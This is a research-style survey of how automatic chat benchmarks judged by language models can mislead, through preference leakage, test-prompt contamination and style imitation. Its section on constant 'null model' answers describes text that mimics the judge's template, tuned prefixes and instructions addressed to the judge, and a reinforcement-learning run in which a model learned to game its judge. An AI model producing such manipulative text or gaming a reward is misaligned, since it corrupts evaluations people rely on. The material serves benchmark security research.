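The effect is hard to see on public leaderboards. Among 41 models, three Vicuna models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Arena. Li, Sun and colleagues call this a substantial impact, but it could easily be chance, because even when two rankings of that many models have a correlation of 0.98, a model's rank typically differs between them by about 2.4 places.

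### Can a judge be right to prefer what it taught?

The leakage score doesn't measure which of two disagreeing judges is closer to what people prefer. So the score alone can't rule out that GPT-4 is a good teacher and a good judge for the same reason.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, provide the best evidence against this defence, although they studied related models rather than students. They had judges from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from the same families on 194 prompts, mostly from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. No judge saw its own answers. Qwen looked heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4) when the measure was how a judge treated its own family compared with the others. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so this measure mostly reflected quality.

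Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared judges. Each family received more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. If the judges were just recognising better answers, adding human verdicts to the analysis should have reduced the effect, but it did not. The human check is imperfect, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

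The study also suggests that predictability explains much of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word for word, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. A student trained to imitate the judge should also write text that is predictable to the judge, but the study did not test this.

Li, Sun and colleagues measured GPT-4's errors on human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the student's rival. Leakage would produce this gap, but so could features of the students' answers that any judge overrates. Ruling that out would require testing an unrelated judge on the same comparisons.

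*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also provides some evidence against leakage. It trained two student models as dental hygiene coaches on data written by Claude. Leakage should have made a Claude judge favour the students more, relative to a GPT judge, as the amount of Claude's data grew. No quality measure showed this in both students. However, the result covers one narrow task, and even the smallest training set, with 1,000 examples, may have been enough to teach Claude's style.

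### Judges from outside the loop

The simplest safeguard is a judge unrelated to either recipe's training data. If recipe A beats recipe B under judges from two families, and only one of those families supplied A's data, leakage is an unlikely explanation. Complete independence is hard to establish because most developers don't disclose their training data, so a judge that looks unrelated may have been trained on outputs from the same model that supplied the recipe's data.

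Panels with judges from different model families reduce the bias. If a GPT-4 judge gives a model eight undeserved points and a Gemini judge gives it none, their average still includes four undeserved points. The panel's makeup also affects which model wins. In Awuni and colleagues' study, a panel with one judge from the same family as a competing model reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

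Asking the judge to be impartial does not help. In Li, Sun and colleagues' test on human-labelled comparisons, the 17.8-point difference rose slightly to 18.3 when the judge was warned against self-preference, and fell only to 15.6 when it reasoned step by step. The most effective method estimated the judge's bias on a separate set of similar comparisons and subtracted it, which reduced the difference to 7.3. Human labels are safest for that set, because labels from another model could introduce that model's own preferences.

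Researchers comparing training methods can avoid much of the problem by giving both methods the same data. That does not work for comparing datasets, as when a team claims that its new GPT-4-written dataset is better than an older human-written one. A GPT-4 judge's verdict on such a claim needs support from people or from an unrelated judge.

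## Training data that overlaps with the test prompts

The test prompts of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are public, and many of them also appear in open collections that teams use for post-training. A recipe whose training data includes these prompts may score higher than one whose data does not, even if it is no better at anything else.

### Four degrees of overlap

Suppose a test prompt from Chatbot Arena asks for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video. Training data can overlap with it in four ways:

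| Degree of overlap | What the training data contains |
|---|---|
| Identical prompt | The same request, word for word |
| Paraphrase | The same request in other words or in another language |
| Same source | A different request that someone typed into Chatbot Arena |
| Same kind | A request for another image-processing program, from an unrelated collection |

Training data is contaminated only if it contains test prompts or close paraphrases of them. Training on prompts of the same kind is ordinary practice. Prompts from the same source as the test do not reveal the test prompts, but they share their topics, phrasing and difficulty, and other teams may not have access to them.

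There is no clear line between a paraphrase of a test prompt and a different prompt of the same kind. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found two GSM8K problems about ages in a family, one in the training set and one in the test set, that differ in little but the names and numbers. They suspect that such pairs teach a model to memorise a solution, but leave open whether this is contamination.

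### What a leaked prompt teaches

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination, where the training data contains only the test question, from input-and-label contamination, where it also contains the answer. Leaked answers can make scores meaningless on tests with an answer key. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B for 16 passes on rephrased test questions with their answers, its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU.

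A request for a travel post about Hawaii has no correct answer to leak. The training data pairs it with a response, often another model's, from which the model being trained learns a good length, structure and level of detail. These habits also help it write a post about Portugal. Compared with leaked exam questions, leaked chat prompts therefore probably help less on the same test item, but similar chat prompts probably help more than similar exam questions do. Deleting the exact test prompts from the training data removes only part of the advantage.

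Some chat prompts, such as MT-Bench's maths questions, have correct answers. If preference data includes a test prompt with GPT-4's ratings of several answers, those ratings act much like labels, because the model learns which answers a GPT-4 judge rates highly for that prompt. A weak model could also raise its AlpacaEval score by memorising the baseline's answers. Identical answers count as half a win, so a model that would normally win 20% of its comparisons could reach 50%.

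### How test prompts get into open training data

Some collections supply both training data and benchmarks. Part of AlpacaEval's test set comes from Open Assistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations that is also popular as training data. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) presents a million conversations from LMSYS's public site and uses them for both purposes. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 45,000 of the conversations, scored 6.03 on MT-Bench, close to Vicuna-7B's 6.17. The paper takes this as a sign that the prompts are about as good as those used for Vicuna, but warns that the conversations may include MT-Bench questions, which weakens the comparison. It also presents a benchmark of 200 difficult prompts drawn from the Chatbot Arena part of the data.

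Li and colleagues selected Arena-Hard's prompts from Chatbot Arena. They used the same method to build a 250-prompt benchmark from WildChat, a log of conversations with ChatGPT. The open recipe Tülu 3 uses 100,000 WildChat prompts for fine-tuning.

Users also enter test prompts into chat logs, because a well-known question is a convenient way to try out a new chatbot. LMSYS found groups of prompts built on the same template and thinks scripts may have submitted them in bulk.

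Data written by language models can contain test questions too. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by text-davinci-003, Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 5,402 prompts in the first version of its preference dataset matched prompts in RewardBench, a test of reward models. Removing the matches from one synthetic subset reduced the total to 445.

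### Three ways to search for overlap

The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a version with runs of eight tokens:

1. Compare only the prompts, because recipes often replace the answers in a dataset with new ones.
2. Mark every token in the test prompt that belongs to an eight-token run also found in a given training prompt.
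3. Count the test prompt as overlapping if a single training prompt accounts for marks on more than half of its tokens.
4. Treat the dataset as contaminated if more than 2% of the prompts in any test overlap with it.

This method catches near-copies, such as a long maths problem with new numbers, but it misses paraphrases. "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" share no run of more than two words. The method also can't match a prompt shorter than eight tokens. It can raise false alarms too, for example when two different multiple-choice questions list the same options.

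The second method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and flags pairs of prompts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The third uses an embedding search to find the training prompts most similar to each test prompt, then a language model such as GPT-4 checks whether any of them is the same question in different words.

Yang and colleagues tested all three methods on questions from three MMLU subjects, using 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the subjects. An F1 score of 1 means that a method found every rephrased pair and flagged none of the random ones.

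| Method | Rephrased in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of ten words | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, standard model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The zeros in the first row look worse than they are, because the rephrasing procedure was designed to discard any version that an overlap check still caught. Embeddings require a similarity threshold, and one that works for algebra fails for sociology because algebra questions resemble one another more than sociology questions do. The Tülu 3 team tried embeddings but could not tell paraphrases from prompts that merely had similar content, so it went back to n-grams.

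A language model check can find overlap that the other methods miss. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some benchmark chat prompts reappeared in collections of RLHF prompts in Chinese, Polish and other languages, sometimes with different numbers. But the model checks only candidates from the embedding search, so a leaked prompt ranked too low stays in the training data.

None of these methods is meant to detect a different prompt from the same source.

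### Measured rates

*Tulu 3* lists public datasets that overlap with more than 5% of the prompts in a test its team uses. Three of them overlap with AlpacaEval:

| Public dataset | Share of AlpacaEval's prompts | Approximate number, out of 805 |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 46.5% | 374 |
| ShareGPT conversations | 19.2% | 155 |
| Open Assistant 2 | 18.3% | 147 |

The true rates are probably higher, because the eight-token method misses most paraphrases. The list has no figures for MT-Bench or Arena-Hard, which are not among the team's tests.

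*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks, including the 2025 version of Arena-Hard, and removed 27, none of which matched Arena-Hard. Prompts that were not identical counted as a match only if they shared both n-grams and something specific, such as a name or a quoted title. The result therefore shows only that this one dataset contained no obvious copies of Arena-Hard prompts.

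### How much a leak can add to the score

A large share of a test can overlap with the training data without raising the score much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, overlapped with Llama 3's pretraining data and that this had virtually no effect on the score. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both the overlap and the estimated gain were high.

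In a paired comparison on AlpacaEval with win rates near 30%, two recipes must differ by about 3.2 points for the gap to be significant. Open Assistant 2 contains 18.3% of the test prompts, so training on it would have to raise a recipe's win rate on those prompts by about 17 points to produce such a gap. The full LMSYS-Chat-1M contains 46.5% of them, so a rise of about 7 points would be enough. A false lead is therefore much more plausible with the full LMSYS-Chat-1M than with Open Assistant 2.

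A team can check for this by scoring the overlapping and the clean prompts separately. If A's lead is just as large on the 431 AlpacaEval prompts that do not match LMSYS-Chat-1M, leaked copies do not explain it. With only 431 prompts, however, the smallest significant difference rises to about 4.4 points. As with preference leakage, the problem is smaller when both methods train on the same data.

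Training on prompts that resemble a benchmark's can affect the score more than training on leaked copies. When the Tülu 3 team left WildChat out of its 8B model's fine-tuning data, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 12.4% to 7.5%, while MMLU fell only from 62.1% to 61.0%. WildChat is not on the list of datasets that overlap with more than 5% of AlpacaEval, so copied prompts could account for the 4.9-point loss only if the model won nearly all of them with WildChat and almost none without it. The team attributes WildChat's benefit to the variety of real users' requests. Preference leakage may also contribute, because the team used the part of WildChat that GPT-4 had answered.

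### Training on data from Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the most direct test of same-source data. The researchers fine-tuned a 7B Cohere base model three times, with identical settings and about 1,300 steps of 128 examples each. Chatbot Arena battles made up 0% of the examples in one run, 30% in another and 70% in the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which concentrates on instruction following, multilingual tasks, maths and code. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

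| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 19-point gain from the first 30% is more than six standard errors, so chance variation in the prompts or the judging cannot explain it. The researchers did not tune the mixtures or the training settings, and they regard the result as a lower bound on what a company with plenty of Arena data could gain.

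They conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena, because MMLU did not improve. That is weak evidence, because MMLU scores can barely change even when a model gets much better at conversation. In Zheng and colleagues' study, fine-tuning a 7B model on about 3,000 conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench score but added only about two points on MMLU. A chat benchmark with prompts from elsewhere would have been a better test. The model without Arena data may have had too little practice at open-ended conversation. If so, chat data from another source might have helped nearly as much. The Arena battles also supplied different answers to learn from, so the gain may not be due to the prompts alone.

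Some of the Arena data may have been near-copies of test prompts, because prompts recur on Arena. In a sample of 197,217 single-turn conversations, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close variants. But the repeated prompts are probably mostly short and simple, and Arena-Hard's selection excludes prompts like these.

The paper's summary describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of up to 112%. Arena objected that the result is not evidence about Chatbot Arena, since the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge instead of human votes. The objection is sound. The researchers had relied on Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with Arena, but a correlation across varied models does not show that training data that raises one model's Arena-Hard score would also make human voters prefer that model.

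The result for Arena-Hard's prompts still holds, and open papers use these prompts to rank recipes. Replacing 30% of the training data raised the win rate by 19 points, whereas SimPO's largest gain over DPO on Arena-Hard was 7.5 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because SimPO's models were compared against a stronger baseline, but a team that compares its method with a rival's published score could still easily mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the method.

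Newer test prompts would solve only part of this problem. Li and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks often, and Yang and colleagues call for fresh, one-time exams. Prompts written after a model was trained cannot be in its training data. But if the new prompts also come from Chatbot Arena, teams with plenty of Arena data keep their advantage.

### Arena Learning: a steep rise without known leaks

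Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Arena Learning*, replaced Arena's voters with a language model and trained on the results. They started with Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 ShareGPT conversations, and had it compete with three other chat models on a large set of prompts. Llama-3-70B judged each pair of answers in both orders. When Mistral lost, the winner's answer became a new training example. Later stages used winning and losing answers as preference pairs for DPO and reinforcement learning. They ran the cycle three times.

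| Test | Initial model | After one cycle | After three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 5.2% | 19.8% | 31.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.2% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| MT-Bench | 6.41 | 7.74 | 8.16 |
| MMLU | 54.4% | 61.5% | 65.7% |

To prevent leaks, Luo and colleagues used an embedding model to find the five training prompts most similar to each test prompt, including those of all three chat benchmarks, and removed them. Removing a fixed number is crude, because a sixth paraphrase of a test prompt would stay in the data, but large-scale copying is unlikely to explain these gains.

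Same-source overlap is still possible, since some of the training prompts came from conversations that Chatbot Arena had released. The training procedure also resembles the test, because both reward answers that a language model prefers in a direct comparison. The improvement could still be real. Learning from better answers to realistic questions is a sensible way to train an assistant, and the 11-point rise on MMLU suggests that the model learned more than what judges prefer. Part of that rise may reflect a weak starting point, as the initial model had been trained on only 10,000 conversations.

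It is harder to tell how much the simulated battles contributed. Luo and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from the same pool in several ways. Choosing examples on which the model had done badly in battle gave an MT-Bench score of 7.23, compared with 6.77 for a random choice. The source of the prompts cannot explain this gap of 0.46, which is about the smallest that would be significant in a paired comparison. But the gap is about a quarter of the total MT-Bench rise of 1.75. A rival method trained on the same prompts, with answers from the same stronger models, might have achieved much of the rest.

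## Constant answers that win: deliberate manipulation of the judge

Even if every test prompt is removed from the training data, someone can still cheat on a benchmark by manipulating the judge. This requires no training and no knowledge of the test prompts.

### A program that never reads the prompt

A null model is a program that returns the same text for every prompt, so a request for a travel post about Hawaii and a question about a cubic equation get identical answers.

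A null model is an unusually clean test of a judge because its answers are useless to everyone. When a judge prefers a longer answer, or one from a model it helped to train, that answer may really be better. People would give a null model no wins, so every win the judge gives it is an error. On MT-Bench, where the lowest grade is 1, a perfect judge would give it 1.0.

A different null test shows the judge two copies of the same answer, so the only correct verdict is a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), gpt-oss, given a neutral judging prompt, picked a winner in two of 102 such comparisons. The test can reveal that a judge invents differences, but it can't show whether the judge is easy to manipulate, because neither copy is written to influence the verdict.

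### What the null models scored

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (October 2024) ran null models on all three benchmarks, with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They began with dozens of persuasive texts written by ChatGPT. Some claimed to be accurate, relevant and complete, and another told the judge to ignore its instructions and name a particular winner. These texts won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

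They then hand-wrote a text that imitates the layout of the judging form. In a final version, they added an opening that a computer search had tuned against the judge.

| Entry | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive texts | under 1% | – | – | – |
| Hand-made imitation of the form | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Tuned version | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
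| Best verified real model at the time | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

On Arena-Hard, the tuned text only matches the best real model, since their confidence intervals overlap. The MT-Bench comparison is rough because the null models' scores cover only first answers and come from GPT-4 Turbo instead of the usual GPT-4. But the exact margin over real models hardly matters, because a null model should get a 0% win rate or an MT-Bench score of 1.0.

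For each benchmark, the search used ten or fewer prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and none of the test prompts, so a contamination check would find nothing wrong.

### How the judge loses its place

An LLM judge receives its instructions, the user's prompt and the answers as one continuous text, divided only by labels and punctuation. It has to infer from this layout where each part begins and ends. If an answer imitates the layout well enough, the judge mistakes part of the answer for part of its template, and then evaluates a comparison that the cheater wrote.

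Randomising the order of the answers doesn't prevent this, because Zheng, Pang and colleagues designed the text to work in either position. In one position, it exploits GPT-4 Turbo's position bias, which is a tendency to pick the first answer when it judges the two equal.

AlpacaEval's length control, introduced to make the benchmark harder to game, raised the null models' scores. A constant text always has the same length, so the length difference varies only with the baseline's answer. For the scores to rise, the fitted regression must have shown the text winning less often against longer answers. The correction removed this effect as a penalty for being short, which multiplied the odds of winning by about 2.3 for the hand-made text and 1.9 for the tuned one. That may be fair to a short but real answer, but a null text would be just as useless if it were longer.

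### Why Llama 3 resisted one text and not the other

On AlpacaEval 2, the hand-made text had a length-controlled win rate of only 2.9% with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. The 70B model is about as good as GPT-4 at judging ordinary answers. It agrees with the majority of crowd workers on 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are worse at following instructions, including those meant to manipulate the judge. The text may also have suited them poorly because it relies partly on a preference for the first answer, whereas Llama-3-70B tends to favour the last.

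Tuning removed this protection. After a search against each Llama judge, the null models scored 95.4% and 95.1%, so a judge's resistance to a text written for another judge is little evidence that it is secure. The search against the Llama judges ran more than twenty times as long as the one against GPT-4 Turbo, so these scores don't show that Llama 3 is easier to cheat. Letting the search use the real test prompts raised the scores only to 99.8% and 99.4%, so keeping the prompts secret would not have helped much.

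### Two defences that failed

Benchmark makers could keep the real judging form secret and publish only paraphrases of it. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested this defense with the Llama-3-8B judge by tuning a text on four paraphrased forms and using it on the official one. Its win rate was 92.1%, nearly as high as that of a text tuned on the official form. The paraphrases probably changed the wording more than the structure, which is what the cheat depends on.

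They also tried a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a small language model finds too hard to predict. It should catch the strings of random-looking characters that automatic searches often produce. To avoid rejecting honest answers, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in any short stretch of the baseline's answers. The hand-made text stayed below it. Honest answers can contain code, tables and unusual names, so a threshold that accepts all of them must be high, and text that imitates a form is fairly predictable.

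### Newer judges and stronger defences

The AlpacaEval results concern a judge from 2023. The closest test of newer judges is *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), although its task is different. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct, rather than comparing two chat answers. The researchers submitted ten constant responses with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase that announces a solution. The table shows how often each judge accepted them and how well it agreed with human verdicts on ordinary responses, measured by kappa.

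| Judge | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. High agreement on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that a judge is hard to cheat.

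The retrained judge in the last row is the most successful defence. Zhao and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The judge then rejected nearly all the empty responses, including kinds it had not seen in training, and its agreement with people did not fall. However, they did not test it on chat comparisons or on texts tuned against it, and the Llama results suggest that tuning is the harder test.

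Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered average acceptance from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B model. Hiding the question worked much better on maths, reducing Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. The judge may have been solving the problem itself and approving its own solution. A chat benchmark can't use this defence, since nobody can say which answer is better without knowing the request.

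In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 15 attacks and eight defences on translation, summarisation, coding and reasoning tasks. In the pairwise tests, an attack succeeded if the judge chose a deliberately poor answer over a reference answer. Breaking the text into different tokens before judging stopped the most attacks but made the judge much worse at evaluating honest answers. Using a language model to screen each answer for manipulation gave a better balance. On AlpacaEval, this would add 805 calls per tested model, which is affordable for a benchmark whose full run costs about $10.

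No family of judges was robust throughout, and reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Like Llama 3, a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform withstood ready-made attacks but not tuned ones, giving inflated scores to optimised texts with long endings.

### From tuning a prompt to fraud

Many ways of pleasing a judge are legitimate. One can distinguish them from manipulation by asking whether a method helps the person reading the answer, or whether the builder discloses it.

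Asking a model for more detail is one of the more honest ways to raise its score, because some users do want more detail. It is misleading, though, for a paper to attribute the gain to a training method.

Choosing among many answers is harder to classify as manipulation. In January 2024, Snorkel AI trained a Mistral-7B model with three rounds of DPO, using a small reward model called PairRM to rank the model's own answers. The trained model scored 30.2% on AlpacaEval 2, according to its model card. When the company generated 16 answers to each prompt and submitted the one PairRM ranked highest, the score rose to 34.9% with no change to the trained model.

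A user would benefit from this selection to the extent that PairRM's rankings match the user's preferences, though it requires generating 16 answers instead of one. But PairRM's rankings may also match the judge's. Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) says that both favoured longer responses, which encouraged the model to write them. The company asked for AlpacaEval to be adjusted for length, although this lowered its own score.

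Dubois and colleagues also list Samba-CoE-v0.2 with and without selection from 16 answers. Selection added 5.2 points to its raw win rate and 3.9 after length control, so length explains only part of the gain. Comparing recipe A with such selection to recipe B with a single answer could easily make the benefit of extra sampling look like a better training method.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena that it had customised for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the publicly released version, and changed their rules. The issue was disclosure. Voters may well have liked the answers they saw, but readers could mistake the score for that of the model Meta had released.

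Adding text addressed to the judge is one of the more fraudulent ways to raise a score, because the text gives the user nothing. It doesn't require a null model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues also appended their text to GPT-3.5's real answers and, after tuning, reached win rates above 90%. This is the more realistic danger, since a casual reader would see a sensible answer first. A program that looks for passages repeated across a model's answers should catch this too, but a cheat could use a language model to vary the wording.

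### What the null model implies for ordinary papers

The null model's 86.5% came from a deliberate attack, so it doesn't indicate how far ordinary scores are from the truth, and it gives no reason to suspect that SimPO or Zephyr won the same way. It does limit what the benchmarks' high correlations with Chatbot Arena can prove, because researchers calculated those correlations on real chat models. A judge that ranks real models well may still give first place to a model designed to exploit it.

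A model can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during training without anyone intending it. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The model had learned to produce stock openings of fewer than 30 tokens, which Qwen2.5-72B, the judge supplying the reward, accepted as correct.

DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs carries less of this risk, because the model can't try out new texts on the judge as it trains. Recipes that repeatedly generate answers, have a model rank them and train on the result, as Snorkel's did, are more exposed. Anyone who read the outputs would notice a total collapse but could easily miss a slight drift towards whatever the ranking model overrates, so researchers who use such a loop should test the result with a judge unlike the one used in training.

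### What leaderboard verification catches

Most entries on AlpacaEval's leaderboard come from contributors who run the evaluation themselves. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a "verified" label means that a core maintainer generated the model's answers and ran the judge. The maintainers do this only for models in the top five, and only once per model, because they lack the resources to do more.

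Verification would expose hand-edited answers or altered verdicts, and it would usually correct a lucky score chosen from several runs. It would not expose a null model, because a maintainer who ran the program would get the same text and much the same score. It also might not reveal selection from 16 answers, because the contributor's script can call the model over the internet, so the maintainer may see only the final answers. Reading a few answers is the better check for a null model, and AlpacaEval makes this possible by requiring contributors to submit them.

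Before October 2024, the best length-controlled win rate was 57.5% among verified models and 78.5% among unverified ones. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the five highest genuine entries in the leaderboard's last update, in December 2024, were all unverified, and a null model labelled "adversarial" ranked above them. A Gemma-2-9B model reached 72.4% through ordinary preference training with SimPO, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. But an unverified score alone doesn't show how the contributor obtained it.

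Human voters would reject a null model at once, but leaderboards based on human votes are also open to attack. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could change the ranking on a site like Chatbot Arena by manipulating the votes if the site lacked bot protection and other defences.

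## Higher judged scores without greater ability: models trained to imitate ChatGPT

A model can also score well without any trick, by learning to write like a more capable one. In 2023, many developers of open recipes fine-tuned a base model on ChatGPT's answers, and some took good ratings from GPT-4 as a sign that their models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The best-known example is the claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Tests with answer keys soon suggested that much of the improvement was in writing style.

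### Eliciting, teaching and passing on a manner

Training a model on a stronger model's answers can elicit an ability, making the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. It can also teach the model an ability it lacked, or it can pass on only the stronger model's style, such as the length, layout and tone of its answers and its habit of refusing certain requests.

Repeated attempts help to tell elicitation from teaching. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, distinguish accuracy, the probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, from capability, the probability of solving it at least once in k attempts:

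capability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60% makes the model far more useful but barely changes its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model fails all 256 times and the trained model often succeeds, the training has probably taught the model something.

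| What the training did | Judged chat score | Answer key, one attempt | Answer key, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited an ability | Rises if the prompts call for it | Rises | Little change |
| Taught an ability | Rises if the prompts call for it | Rises | Rises |
| Passed on only a manner | Rises | Flat or lower | Flat |

A higher judged score is compatible with every row.

Drawing out an ability that a model already has can take a lot of training. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure the size of the shortest program they can find that brings a model to a given score, including any data or weights in the program. Pretrained models could reach strong scores on maths, translation and instruction following, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, a few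 kilobytes were often enough.

### The imitation models of 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5B) and LLaMA (7B and 13B) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this output came from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which.

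The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Two equally good models would each reach 70% if 40% of comparisons were ties, so the result suggests near parity at most. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

More imitation data soon stopped raising these ratings, and it didn't help on tests with answer keys. On MMLU, Natural Questions and the programming test HumanEval, the models trained on broad ChatGPT data scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Larger base models did better on all three.

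The extra data did make the model's answers more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explains a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT does, but its explanation is completely wrong.

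People and GPT-4 largely agreed in this study, so making the judge match human votes more closely would not have exposed the problem. Gudibande and colleagues think that crowd workers without expertise or much time miss such errors. They also left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably.

Targeted data worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA on those alone. ChatGPT scores 31 on Natural Questions.

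| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The targeted data closed 64% of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT. The 6,000 answers of a few words each probably contained few of the facts tested, so the training seems to have drawn out knowledge the model already had. Format probably matters too, because the test counts only exact matches, which favours a model trained to answer in a few words and penalises one trained to chat. For the same reason, the drop from 20 to 15 doesn't prove that the conversations made LLaMA forget anything.

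### Twelve datasets and one judge

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, compared twelve fine-tuning datasets on the same 13B LLaMA model. These are the results for six of them, with AlpacaEval in its first version:

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – |
| Flan V2 (language tasks) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
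| CoT (step-by-step reasoning) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

The dataset with the best maths score has one of the lowest AlpacaEval scores. When GPT-4's answers replaced the original ones in Alpaca, the AlpacaEval score rose by 41 points, while scores on the other three tests rose by two to seven.

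AlpacaEval scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. This number reflects both length and variety of words, since only a fairly long answer can have many different tokens. Wang and colleagues don't believe that GPT-4 merely counts words, and the correlation alone doesn't show that it does. Models trained on short answers to language tasks may also have scored lower because they were poor at open-ended requests.

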